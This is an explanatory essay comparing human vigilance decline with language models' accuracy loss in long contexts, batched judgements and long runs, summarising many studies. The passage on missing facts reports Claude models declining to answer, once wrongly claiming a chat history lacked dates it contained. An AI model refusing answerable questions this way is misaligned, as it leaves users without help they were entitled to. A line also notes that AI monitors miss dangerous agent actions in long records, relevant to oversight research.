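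Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement. The right multiplier depends on how many tokens score close to the top. Let N(t) be the number of tokens within t points of the highest score, including the highest itself. The critical multiplier is the largest value of

ln N(t) / t

over all gaps t. Below this scale, attention cannot separate the top competitors, and far above it, nearly all the weight goes to one token. A million competitors 10 points behind require a β of about 1.4, while a hundred competitors 2 points behind require 2.3. A few close rivals can therefore matter more than a very long text.

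Hayase and Karakida's experiments are also evidence against a universal rule. Qwen-7B-Chat predicted text beyond its training length best when β grew roughly as ln n raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a small GPT model that learned its own multipliers, the power was only 0.4 to 0.5. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that even one rule per model is too crude, because different heads need different scaling.

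Rescaling can greatly improve accuracy when a model reads texts longer than those it was trained on. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on texts of about 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, one model found the right entry among several similar ones 4 percent of the time. Multiplying its scores by a factor that reached 1.14 at that length raised this to 97 percent. At 128,000 tokens, rescaling raised accuracy from zero to 48 percent. It helped much less when the model had to follow a chain of variables, where accuracy at 32,000 tokens rose from 5 to 18 percent. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a multiplier that grew with position improved retrieval from long texts more than a constant one did.

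Sharper attention does not always help. When Gao and colleagues multiplied the attention scores of Llama-3.1-8B by about 1.11, its accuracy fell. They suggest that the change disrupted patterns the model had learned with ordinary scores. Hu's model may have had more room to improve because its input texts were far longer than any in its training. Sharpening also hurts when the wrong token scores highest, because it shifts even more attention to that token.

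Hu and colleagues found that a model must also concentrate its attention on the right text. They compared two designs that attend to only a limited number of text blocks at a time. Both kept attention similarly concentrated as the input grew. But at 64,000 tokens, the first design gave the block with the needed fact the top rank in at least one layer 98 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the second. The first still found single facts with 99 percent accuracy at 512,000 tokens, 64 times its training length, while the second's accuracy had fallen to 25 percent by 32,000 tokens.

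Some spreading of attention may be useful. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) measured how many of the most-attended tokens a model needs to predict a passage nearly as well as it does with all the tokens. For the same passage, that number grew as the researchers added preceding text, perhaps because more of the text was relevant.

### Distractors do more harm than filler

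Text on the same subject as the question is likely to get a score close to the answer's, so it should lower accuracy more than unrelated text does. Gao and colleagues tested this with contexts of 128,000 tokens in which one passage contained the answer to a question. The other passages were filler and hard distractors, which a search system had matched to the question but which did not answer it.

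Accuracy fell steeply with the first few hard distractors and then leveled off. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, making 10 percent of the other passages hard distractors caused 58 percent of the loss that came from making all of them hard.

The dilution formula predicts this pattern. Suppose the passage with the answer scores 9 and 100 other passages each score 1. The answer gets 97 percent of the weight. If ten of the others score 8 instead, its share drops to 21 percent, and if all 100 do, it drops to 3 percent, so the first ten account for four-fifths of the loss.

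Measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B fit this account. In the heads that retrieve information, the passage with the answer scored 7 to 10 points higher than filler but only 2 to 3 points higher than hard distractors. On average, hard distractors scored 5.8 points higher than filler, so a token in a hard distractor got about 340 times as much attention weight as a token of filler.

Another of Gao's results is hard to explain by dilution alone. The researchers shortened a 131,000-token context either by removing hard distractors while keeping about 26,000 tokens of random Wikipedia passages, or by removing random passages while keeping about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors. Removing the hard distractors should have helped far more, but the two methods helped about equally down to 47,000 tokens. They diverged only at 27,000 tokens, when the first method had removed nearly all the hard distractors.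 Random passages may compete more strongly than the repeated filler used for the measurements, or shorter input may help for a reason other than reduced competition.

### Weak clues fail sooner in long text

In a report also called *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) of the startup Chroma tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, which gives it a commercial interest in the problems of long contexts, but it published its code so that others could repeat the tests.

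In the main experiment, the researchers hid a sentence answering a question at 11 positions in texts of eight lengths. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. They wrote eight versions of the answer, some close to the question's wording and others only loosely related to it. In short texts, the stronger models did well with both kinds. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the loosely related answers. The answer's position made no notable difference, so the drop came from the length of the text.

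Dilution is a plausible explanation. A weaker match should have a smaller lead in attention score, which may be enough in a short text but not in a long one. With 100 competitors, a lead of 7 gives the match 92 percent of the weight, and a lead of 10 gives it nearly all. With 10,000 competitors, its share falls to 10 percent for a lead of 7 and 69 percent for a lead of 10.

Adobe's opera-house test, which also used questions with little word overlap, showed similar losses. According to Lee, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94 percent accuracy in short prompts to 48 percent at 32,000 tokens, and Llama 4 Scout fell from 82 to 22 percent. Accuracy dropped further when the question named the state instead of the city, which added an inference step. Hong and colleagues point out that most of Adobe's questions also require outside knowledge, so little word overlap may not be the only reason for the losses.

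They also added distractors to their own test, such as advice from a professor instead of a classmate. One distractor reduced accuracy, four reduced it further, and the effects were larger in longer texts. All 18 models did better on average when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Dilution alone would not explain this difference, because the number of competing tokens was the same. The researchers do not know the cause.

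A more realistic test used 306 questions about chat histories that averaged 113,000 tokens. Each question was asked twice, once with the full history and once with only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Extended reasoning helped with both versions but did not close the gap. This shows the benefit of removing irrelevant text, but it does not isolate the effect of length, because the full histories also contained distractors and required the model to search.

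### Missing a fact or declining to answer

The Claude models had the largest gaps in the chat-history test, mainly because they often declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that a chat history lacked the necessary dates, although it included them. In the distractor test, GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. In signal detection terms, the Claude models appear to have used a stricter criterion for answering, so their lower accuracy does not necessarily mean they were worse at recognizing the evidence.

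*Not All Needles Are Found* provides data to estimate the two separately for GPT-5-mini. The researchers asked it about facts in a long novel and measured how often it invented answers, then repeated the test with an instruction to say so if the answer was not in the text. In the table, I is the rate of invented answers, and d′ is a rough calculation from the published percentages, with invented answers counted as false alarms and correctly retrieved facts as hits.

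| Input and instruction | Facts found | I | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lengths, ordinary | 96% | 26% | 2.4 |
| All lengths, told not to invent | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Full 272,000-token window, ordinary | 89% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Full window, told not to invent | 72% | 10% | 1.9 |

The instruction made the model more cautious but barely changed d′, whereas a full window reduced d′ with either instruction. Avoiding invented answers therefore meant missing more facts at full length, where the instruction reduced the share of facts found by 17 points, compared with 6 points across all lengths. These results come from one model, however, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found at least 97 percent of the facts in a full million-token window with either instruction.

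### When the model has already found the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer input can reduce accuracy even when a model finds everything it needs. They used four kinds of short problem: adding three numbers from a list of 50, school math, multiple-choice questions and coding. The necessary facts came first, then up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays, then the question.

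In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to copy out the facts and the question exactly. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2 percent. On the addition task, its accuracy fell 59 points within the first 7,000 tokens, while its copying score fell only 8 points.

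The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which should be much less distracting. Accuracy still fell by at least 7 points at 30,000 tokens for both Llama and another small open model, Mistral-7B. In some tests, it also fell by up to 20 points when the spaces came first and the facts were right next to the question.

Finally, they masked the filler between the facts and the question so that the model could not attend to it. The facts and the question kept their positions. The table shows accuracy with different amounts of masked filler.

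| Model and task | No filler | 7,500 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, addition | 97% | 62% | 47% |
| Llama, school math | 86% | 83% | 67% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 63% | 47% | 42% |
| Llama, coding | 57% | 35% | 7% |
| Mistral, addition | 66% | 55% | 32% |
| Mistral, school math | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 54% | 46% | 42% |
| Mistral, coding | 35% | 26% | 27% |

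Masked filler cannot dilute the model's attention, so these losses must have another cause, most likely the increased distance between the facts and the question. Distance cannot explain the losses when the facts were next to the question, but the model could attend to the blank spaces in that test, which may have diluted its attention. The tests show that accuracy can fall without added dilution and that it can fall without added distance, but no single test removed both.

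Mistral's accuracy on math problems with 26,000 tokens of filler rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent when it first copied the relevant facts into a new, short prompt. This supports the view that the models could find facts they failed to use.

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every addition problem right. On school math, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. The researchers did not test whether these models could copy out the facts, so the evidence for perfect retrieval comes only from the two small models.

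### Lengths that training did not prepare the model for

Du and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss seen with masked filler to training that favored some positions over others. A model that has rarely seen a question 30,000 tokens away from the facts needed to answer it may handle that distance poorly, even if it has nothing else to attend to.

Hu's small models provide more direct evidence that training length matters. A model with ordinary rotary position encoding found single facts with 100 percent accuracy at 8,000 tokens, its training length, and 0 percent at 16,000. The longer distances between tokens produced rotations that had not occurred in training. YaRN, a method that adjusts the rotations and sharpens attention, raised accuracy to 99 percent at 16,000 tokens and 44 percent at 128,000 without retraining.

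Another model in the study had no explicit position encoding. As it trained longer on 8,000-token texts, its average accuracy at that length rose from 82 to 89 percent, but its accuracy at 128,000 tokens fell from 42 to 1 percent. It apparently learned patterns specific to short texts. These are extreme cases, because developers of long-context models usually train them on long texts as well. A milder version of this problem could arise if long texts are a small part of the training.

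### How large the loss is in late 2026

The strongest models have improved quickly on difficult retrieval tests. In the eight-needle version of MRCR, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model has to retrieve the response to a particular one, such as the sixth. The other seven act as distractors. The table combines figures from *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model.

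| Model | Input length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million tokens | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and lost less than 4 points in the longest range. GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points, falling from 91.5 to 73.8 percent. On this task, the best model can now distinguish similar items across hundreds of thousands of tokens.

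Longer input lowers accuracy more when a model has to work through all of it. The GraphWalks test gives the model a long list of links between coded items, and one task is to follow the links outward from a starting item. The score penalizes both missed items and wrong ones. Agentpedia, an online guide to AI models, reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on this task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On a simpler task, finding the items that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. Hong and colleagues note that a longer GraphWalks input also contains a larger network to search, so the drop in Mythos 5's score on the first task reflects a harder problem as well as a longer text.

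Accuracy can still fall sharply on much shorter inputs if they contain many plausible alternatives, such as the unanswered math problems in Zhang's test. When a model checks a long record, the number of entries that resemble the one it needs may therefore matter more than the record's total length.

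## Whether language models decline over a long run of judgements

Most of the tests so far ask a model one question about one text. A person on watch makes the same judgement thousands of times, so the nearest equivalent for a model is a long run of similar judgements in a single context. Some researchers put many items into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each, which is called batching. The model then has every item available before it writes its first verdict. Others present one item at a time and keep the model's earlier answers in the context. This second method is closer to a watch, because Mackworth's observers could not see later pointer movements in advance either.

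### Many items in one prompt

Batching is popular because sending the instructions once per batch, instead of once per item, saves money. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested how batching affects accuracy. They took 3,962 tweets that research assistants had already labelled and gave them to eight commercial models in batches of 1 to 1,000. They asked the models for labels such as each tweet's topic or whether it concerned content moderation.

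With up to 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight models stayed within 2 percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets. From 250 tweets upwards, the results depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, and the Google and Alibaba models lost 3 or 4 points by 1,000 tweets. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points. The researchers' software could not read the format of many of their replies, so some of that loss may have been a failure to produce a complete list of labels.

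The yes-or-no question about content moderation is the most like a detection task, and most models lost 5 to 9 points on it by 1,000 tweets. But 59 percent of the tweets were relevant, so they are poor stand-ins for rare signals. Pipal and colleagues also report accuracy without separating hits from false alarms, so the loss could come from lower sensitivity, a different criterion or both. Several models did better on the topic question in large batches, possibly because the other tweets helped clarify the boundaries between categories.

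Accuracy starts to fall at fewer items per prompt when the model is smaller or the items are harder. Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, put up to 64 items in one prompt for Qwen3 models of three sizes (4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training). Accuracy held up to roughly 16 items per prompt for sorting news by topic and roughly 8 for solving school math problems. Beyond that it fell sharply, most of all for the smallest model.

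A medical study comes closer to a human monitoring task, because most of the items to be judged are irrelevant. People who write a systematic review, which gathers all the research on a question, first sift through hundreds of search results to find the relevant ones. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, gave four models 790 references from a review of stem cell treatment for heart attacks, of which 93 (11.8 percent) were relevant. The models received between 1 and 790 references per prompt and had to give a verdict and a one-sentence reason for each reference. The researchers repeated every condition ten times and reported how often the models missed relevant references and how often they wrongly included irrelevant ones.

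GPT-5-mini declined steeply. The table gives its results, with d′ and c calculated from the published averages.

| References per prompt | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 4% | 4.1 | −0.3 |
| 200 | 88% | 2–4% | about 3.1 | about 0.4 |
| 400 | 48% | 8% | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Between 200 and 400 references, hits fell and false alarms rose. A change of criterion would move both in the same direction, so GPT-5-mini must have become worse at telling relevant references from irrelevant ones. No other study of long runs shows a loss of sensitivity so clearly. Still, the 95 percent interval for false alarms at 400 references ran from 0 to 19 percent, so the ten runs differed a great deal. A few runs in which the verdicts were matched to the wrong reference numbers could account for much of the drop.

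The other models had no such decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98 percent of the relevant references with all 790 in one prompt. GPT-5 found 97 to 99 percent in batches of 10 to 200 but failed to return a usable table at 400. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved, from 85 percent when it received references one at a time to 98 percent in batches of 200. However, averages over a whole batch cannot show whether misses became more common towards its end, which is what a test for vigilance decrement would need to measure.

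### Verdicts that depend on the neighbours

Accuracy can stay level while many individual verdicts change. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge whether online comments were harmful, whether students' short answers were correct, and how many stars a reviewer had given. Each task had 2,000 items. The models judged every item alone and in three random batches of 25.

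On the first two tasks, moving an item to a new random batch changed 11 to 22 percent of decisions. Trivial edits, such as rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels, changed only 4 to 8 percent. One model graded a student's answer as correct when it was presented alone, partly correct in two batches and correct again in a third, each time with high confidence. Star ratings were much easier, and a new batch changed only 3 to 4 percent of those decisions.

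Yet batching hardly changed sensitivity. Xie and Alanwar measured sensitivity with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The criterion does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010.

The two findings are compatible because small shifts in score matter only near the threshold. Suppose the scores follow a normal curve with the threshold at its median, and that a share D of their variance comes from the rest of the batch. Two random batches then disagree on a share of items equal to

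arccos(1 − D) / π

If D is 1 percent, 4.5 percent of decisions change, rising to 14.4 percent if D is 10 percent. Some items cross the threshold upwards and others downwards, so the overall score barely changes. Changed verdicts are also not always worse. Xie and Alanwar compared single verdicts with the majority verdict from 15 batches. Where the two disagreed, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

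Two models adopted a stricter criterion when they judged comments in batches. Gemma-4 flagged 49 percent of comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31 percent in batches, and Granite went from 59 to 43 percent. AUROC rose slightly for both. In most of the recent vigilance experiments, people also adopt a stricter criterion without losing sensitivity. But Qwen3-4B and GLM-4 flagged about as many comments in batches as they did one at a time, and comparing these two conditions doesn't show whether a model's criterion changes over the course of a run.

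The little evidence comparing early and late judgements suggests that decisions become less stable near the start of a run and then change little. When the researchers reordered an item's neighbours and left the item where it was, 4 percent of decisions changed for items in first place, compared with 9.9 to 11.8 percent for items in 7th, 13th, 19th and 25th place. Increasing the batch size from five items to fifty also made only a small difference. With five items per prompt, 9 to 16 percent of decisions differed from those on single items, and with fifty, 12 to 23 percent did. If performance declined with each judgement, the difference between five items and fifty should have been larger.

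Part of the effect comes from the model's own earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar stopped the models partway through a reply and replaced the verdicts already written with verdicts from another batch, leaving the comments or answers being judged unchanged. This changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions on the next item. Swapping the texts of the neighbouring items while keeping the verdicts changed 9 to 26 percent. The experiments used fairly small models, but four larger ones, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, still changed 6 to 15 percent of their decisions when the items were placed in a new batch.

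### When relevant papers are rare

People on watch become reluctant to report signals when signals are rare. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, provide some evidence on whether models do the same. They had Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini screen papers for five software engineering reviews, both one at a time and 20 to a prompt. The share of relevant papers ranged from 2.9 to 53 percent across the reviews. Batching changed 6 to 27 percent of Llama's decisions per review and 1 to 14 percent of GPT-5-mini's.

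The table shows how batching changed the share of papers that each model included, in percentage points.

| Relevant papers in the review | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

When judging papers in batches, Llama included more papers where relevant ones were scarce and far fewer where they were plentiful. Its criterion seems to shift towards including a middling share of papers, whatever the batch contains. Human observers instead report less when signals are scarce.

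In the review where 3.5 percent of papers were relevant, batching led Llama to include 101 papers that it had excluded when it saw them singly, and 29 of these were relevant. The published totals imply that it also dropped 13 relevant papers it had previously included. Overall, hits rose by 16, out of 71 relevant papers, and false alarms rose by 72, as happens when a criterion becomes more lenient. On a score that penalizes missed papers heavily, Llama did better with batching in two of the reviews and worse in three, so there was no general loss.

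The models' decisions changed little when they were told how common relevant papers were. When Llama screened papers in batches, adding the true share to the prompt changed none of its 6,642 decisions. An ideal observer would use this information to adjust its β, which, if both kinds of error are equally bad, should fall from about 33 to 0.9 between the first review and the last.

Hida and colleagues call the link with rarity an observed pattern. The evidence for it is thin, because only one of the five reviews was balanced and the reviews differ in subject as well as in their share of relevant papers.

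### One item at a time

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used a task much more like a watch. Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning switched off, received 400 short records one after another, and each of its answers stayed in the context. For each record it had to write a running count, copy out a code and add two numbers. It also had to report a duplicate if the code had already appeared. These duplicates were the signals, and they made up about 5 percent of records. There were 20 runs, and the context never exceeded about 24,000 tokens.

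| | First 200 records | Last 200 records |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, when the code had appeared 5 or 40 records earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| False alarms on new codes | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

At a constant distance, the model missed no more duplicates late in the run than early on. It made many more false alarms, although they were still only 1 percent of new codes. These figures give a fall in d′ from about 5.0 to 4.1 and in c from about 1.0 to 0.3, but the early values are uncertain because they depend on a single false alarm. The model became more likely to report a code as a duplicate and somewhat worse at telling duplicates from new codes. On a typical human watch, by contrast, hits fall and false alarms fall or stay level.

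The likely reason is that the context held more and more earlier codes to confuse with a new one, with hundreds by the end of the run. Serval's design cannot separate the effect of the number of judgements from that of context length or the number of stored codes. Signal probability also changed, because a duplicate of a code from 300 records earlier can only occur late in the run. Serval's counts imply that duplicates rose from about 3.5 percent of records in the first half to 6.5 percent in the second.

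Performance was more stable on the simpler parts of the task. The running count was right at all 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed between about 0.4 and 0.5 percent per step, although the data cannot rule out a rise of up to about 2.3 times. If making hundreds of judgements degraded the model in general, it should have become worse at these parts as well.

A shorter task produced a much clearer decline. In the n-back test, which psychologists use to study working memory, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) gave models 50 series of 24 letters, in which a third of the letters were matches. The models also had to name the earlier letter each time, so the researchers could see which rule they were following.

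Gemma 2 27B began the 2-back task correctly, comparing each letter with the one two places back. It drifted towards comparing neighbouring letters, and by about halfway through the series it was using this simpler 1-back rule more often than the 2-back rule. Qwen 1.5 14B used the 1-back rule from the start. Llama 3.1 70B followed the 2-back rule almost perfectly to the end and declined only slightly on the 3-back task.

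A model that compares neighbouring letters instead of letters two places apart is doing the wrong task, which is different from losing sensitivity or shifting its criterion. It may compare neighbours flawlessly, but its answers don't depend on whether letters match two places back. A researcher who looked only at hits and false alarms would calculate a d′ near zero and conclude that the model could no longer recognize a match. Similarly, researchers in an earlier study gave GPT-3.5 the same test and attributed its low scores to a working memory limit of about three items, like that of humans. Hu and Lewis attribute those scores at least partly to a failure to keep to the task. An agent that breaks a rule late in a session after following it for hours may be failing in a similar way.

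### Errors that stay in the context

Hu and Lewis suspected that a model's own mistakes caused it to drift from one rule to another within 24 letters. They tested this by writing 1-back answers into the start of the series. The more they inserted, the more often Gemma gave 1-back answers afterwards, despite instructions and a worked example to the contrary. Correct answers had a much weaker effect.

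*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates this effect more cleanly. It measured a model's accuracy at turn 100 of a long task while varying the share of earlier turns that contained errors. Every condition had the same number of turns, so neither turn count nor text length could explain a difference. Accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Long context separately reduced accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy this way but were just as prone to self-conditioning. According to Serval, the paper also found that self-conditioning disappears when models reason before they answer.

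Serval's count is an extreme case. At about the hundredth record, Serval changed the count in the model's own answer to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. Putting irrelevant text before each record also made the count go wrong in every run, but had no clear effect on copying or adding.

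Wrong answers earlier in a conversation can also mislead newer commercial models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solve each problem with and without such answers in the context. If the wrong answers lowered accuracy by a similar amount on every problem, models would still do best on the same problems, and the two sets of results would be strongly correlated. With two wrong answers in the context, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so how often GPT-4.1 normally solved a problem was a poor predictor of how often it solved it after wrong answers.

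Self-conditioning can produce a curve that resembles a vigilance decrement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's error rate is 2 percent plus half the share of errors in its record so far. The error rate then climbs from 2 percent and levels off at 4 percent, since 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04. If the multiplier is 0.9 instead of 0.5, it levels off at 20 percent. Performance gets worse early in the run and then settles, much as it does for people on watch, but without fatigue, so the shape of the curve is poor evidence about its cause.

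Scores for whole runs are weaker evidence still. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and other models could produce long series of simple answers, for example to arithmetic problems, and measured how often an entire series was right. This rate stayed high for short series and dropped beyond a certain length. Some drop would occur even if accuracy per item never declined. A model that gets each item right 99.9 percent of the time completes 100 items without an error 90 percent of the time and 1,000 items 37 percent of the time. A steeper drop would mean that accuracy changes along the series or that errors come in clusters, but a score for the whole series does not show which.

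### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, did propose to call a model's decline fatigue. They mean the way a model's text can deteriorate as it writes a long reply, for instance by repeating itself, and they built a Fatigue Index to track this token by token. It combines three signals from inside the model:

- Prompt attention (A) is the share of attention in the model's last layer that goes to the opening part of the prompt.
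- Entropy (E) measures how widely the model spreads its predictions for the next token. Low entropy often goes with repetition, and very high entropy with indecision.
- Drift (D) is the distance between the model's current internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and its state at the end of the prompt.

The index turns each signal into a penalty between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

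FI = 0.40 (1 − A) + 0.35 φ(E) + 0.25 φ(D)

Here φ(E) is zero when entropy is between 3.8 and 5.0 and grows outside that range. φ(D) grows with distance up to a cap. If prompt attention falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the index rises by 0.16.

Marwah and colleagues ran most of their tests on OPT-2.7B, a small model, using 27,405 replies to questions from three standard collections. The index rose sharply within the first five tokens and then slowly towards about 0.94. It works as a detector of repetitive text. Its correlation with the amount of repetition in a reply was between 0.82 and 0.86, and on one collection it picked out the most repetitive quarter of replies with an AUROC of 0.98.

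The index is much less convincing as a measure of anything like fatigue. Repetitive text has low entropy almost by definition, so the index partly predicts one of its own components, as the researchers acknowledge. The best single signal did nearly as well as all three combined, with an AUROC of about 0.95. Low prompt attention, which carries the most weight, scored 0.31 by itself, worse than chance. The researchers gave it the most weight because they expect prompt attention to govern how well a model follows instructions, but these tests did not measure instruction-following. Prompt attention also tends to fall as a reply grows simply because attention is spread over more text.

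The tests were also small. The nine models had 1 to 13 billion parameters, no reply was longer than 120 tokens, and the long condition in a test of context length had 1,446 tokens, a small fraction of what current models can take in. None of the tasks involved detecting signals over a run of judgements, so the index cannot show a change in sensitivity or criterion. Marwah and colleagues say the name is an intentional analogy and warn against taking it literally. Even as an analogy it is strained, because five words would be too little work to fatigue a person.

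### Rare events and long runs

A watch combines a long run with rare signals, so a model study needs to vary the two separately to find out which one matters. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, went furthest in making the event rare. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters repeatedly called a software tool whose failure rate Mao set at eight levels, from one call in five to one in 10,000. Mao measured how many words the models used to explain a failure and how confident they said they were.

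The runs were too short to test the rarest failure rates. None had more than 50 calls, and at a failure rate of one in 10,000, the chance that 50 calls all succeed is 0.9999^50, or 99.5 percent. None of the 90 runs at the three lowest rates contained a failure. Mao then added runs with one guaranteed failure each. In these runs, a note in the context described a streak of 1,000 to 10,000 earlier successes, and artificial entries replaced many of the calls, so the models had not worked through a long uneventful run themselves.

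When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest when one call in 20 failed, averaging 28 words, compared with 17 to 19 words at the three rarest rates. A statistical test could not distinguish this curve from a flat line. Length is also a poor measure of detection, because a model can explain at length that nothing is wrong. For example, in the runs where nobody told the models that a failure had occurred, Qwen3-8B described the faulty result and called it normal in two of three cases, while Llama 3.1 8B flagged it as unusual in two of three. Three cases per model are far too few to estimate a hit rate, and without a count of false alarms the study cannot show a change in either sensitivity or criterion.

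Frontier models that read long records of AI agents' work miss more of the dangerous actions in them as the records grow.

The table shows what each study of repeated yes-or-no judgements did with signal probability and run length.

| Study | Signal probability | Run length |
|---|---|---|
| Pipal and colleagues, relevance task | Fixed at 59% | Varied from 1 to 1,000 |
| Fagerberg and colleagues | Fixed at 11.8% | Varied from 1 to 790 |
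| Xie and Alanwar | Fixed within each task | Mostly 25, with some runs of 5, 10 and 50 |
| Hida and colleagues | Varied from 2.9% to 53% | Fixed at 20 |
| Serval | Rose during the run | 400, comparing early with late |
| Hu and Lewis | Fixed at one-third | 24, comparing early with late |
| Mao | Varied from 0.01% to 20% | At most 15, 30 or 50 |

Several of these studies vary either run length or how common failures are while holding the other fixed, but none varies both independently. Mao comes closest, but failures were most common in the shortest runs, so the two changed together.

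The missing experiment would cross rare and common signals with short and long runs, place the same items early in some runs and late in others, and count false alarms as well as hits. Measuring a hit rate of about 80 percent with a standard error of 5 points takes 64 signals. At the rate of Mackworth's clock, one signal per 150 events, each stretch of the run would need 9,600 events. Testing people on this scale would take a large group of volunteers and many tedious hours, but researchers could run hundreds of watches at once with a model.

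## Which causes the two declines share

If people and models decline for the same reason, whatever speeds up or slows down the decline in one should do the same in the other. The table compares the two declines on eight properties.

| Property | People on a watch | Language models | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery after rest | Even short breaks help | A pause changes nothing, but a shorter context can help | No |
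| Feedback | Often slows the decline, sometimes even when false | Correcting a fact helps; the effect of a bare score is unknown | Unclear |
| Motivation and stakes | Rewards help somewhat | Offers of reward rarely help, but instructions to try hard can | Mostly no |
| Event rate | Faster events can make the loss steeper | The time between items has no effect | No |
| Signal probability | Rarer signals lead to fewer reports | Varies by model, and one showed the reverse | Unclear |
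| Position | No recovery for the last signals of a watch | Often better at the start or end of the context | No |
| Similar distractors | More errors | More errors | Yes |
| Accumulated material | Observers need not remember past events | Earlier text stays in use and can mislead | Mostly no |

### Rest, pace and feedback

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, note that people recover quickly after brief breaks. A pause does not help a model, which does no work between messages and will continue a conversation the same way however long the user is away. Shortening the context can help. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, Mistral's accuracy on math problems nearly doubled when it copied the relevant facts into a new prompt.

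Event rate also depends on time. Klein and Feltmate report psychologist Michael Posner's suggestion that a rapid stream of events makes the brain less efficient at processing signals that resemble them, while a slow stream mainly lowers general alertness. Neither process has an obvious counterpart in a model, which does the same calculation on an item whether it arrives a second or an hour after the last one.

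Klein and Feltmate report that Broadbent, reviewing the evidence, concluded that detections do not decline when signals are not brief. This is consistent with lapses of attention causing the decline, because an observer who drifts off can still catch a lasting signal on looking back. Models miss things even though everything in their context stays available until they answer, so looking away at the wrong moment cannot explain their misses.

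Feedback is harder to compare. Robison and colleagues showed some of their students an accuracy score after every 90 characters. In the nine-minute task, d′ fell by 0.03 per block with feedback, compared with 0.17 without it. In the 18-minute version, feedback reduced the decline but did not remove it. In a third experiment, with 281 students at another university, feedback showed no benefit. Those students performed better overall, which may have left less for feedback to improve.

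Robison and colleagues also cite older experiments in which false feedback helped. If a made-up score can help people monitor, the benefit cannot come entirely from learning about their mistakes. By contrast, a reminder of the correct count corrected Serval's model, and a false count misled it for the rest of the run. But the count was part of the model's task, while a score only evaluates performance, so a fair comparison would give models true and false scores during a long run.

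### Rarity, distractors and earlier answers

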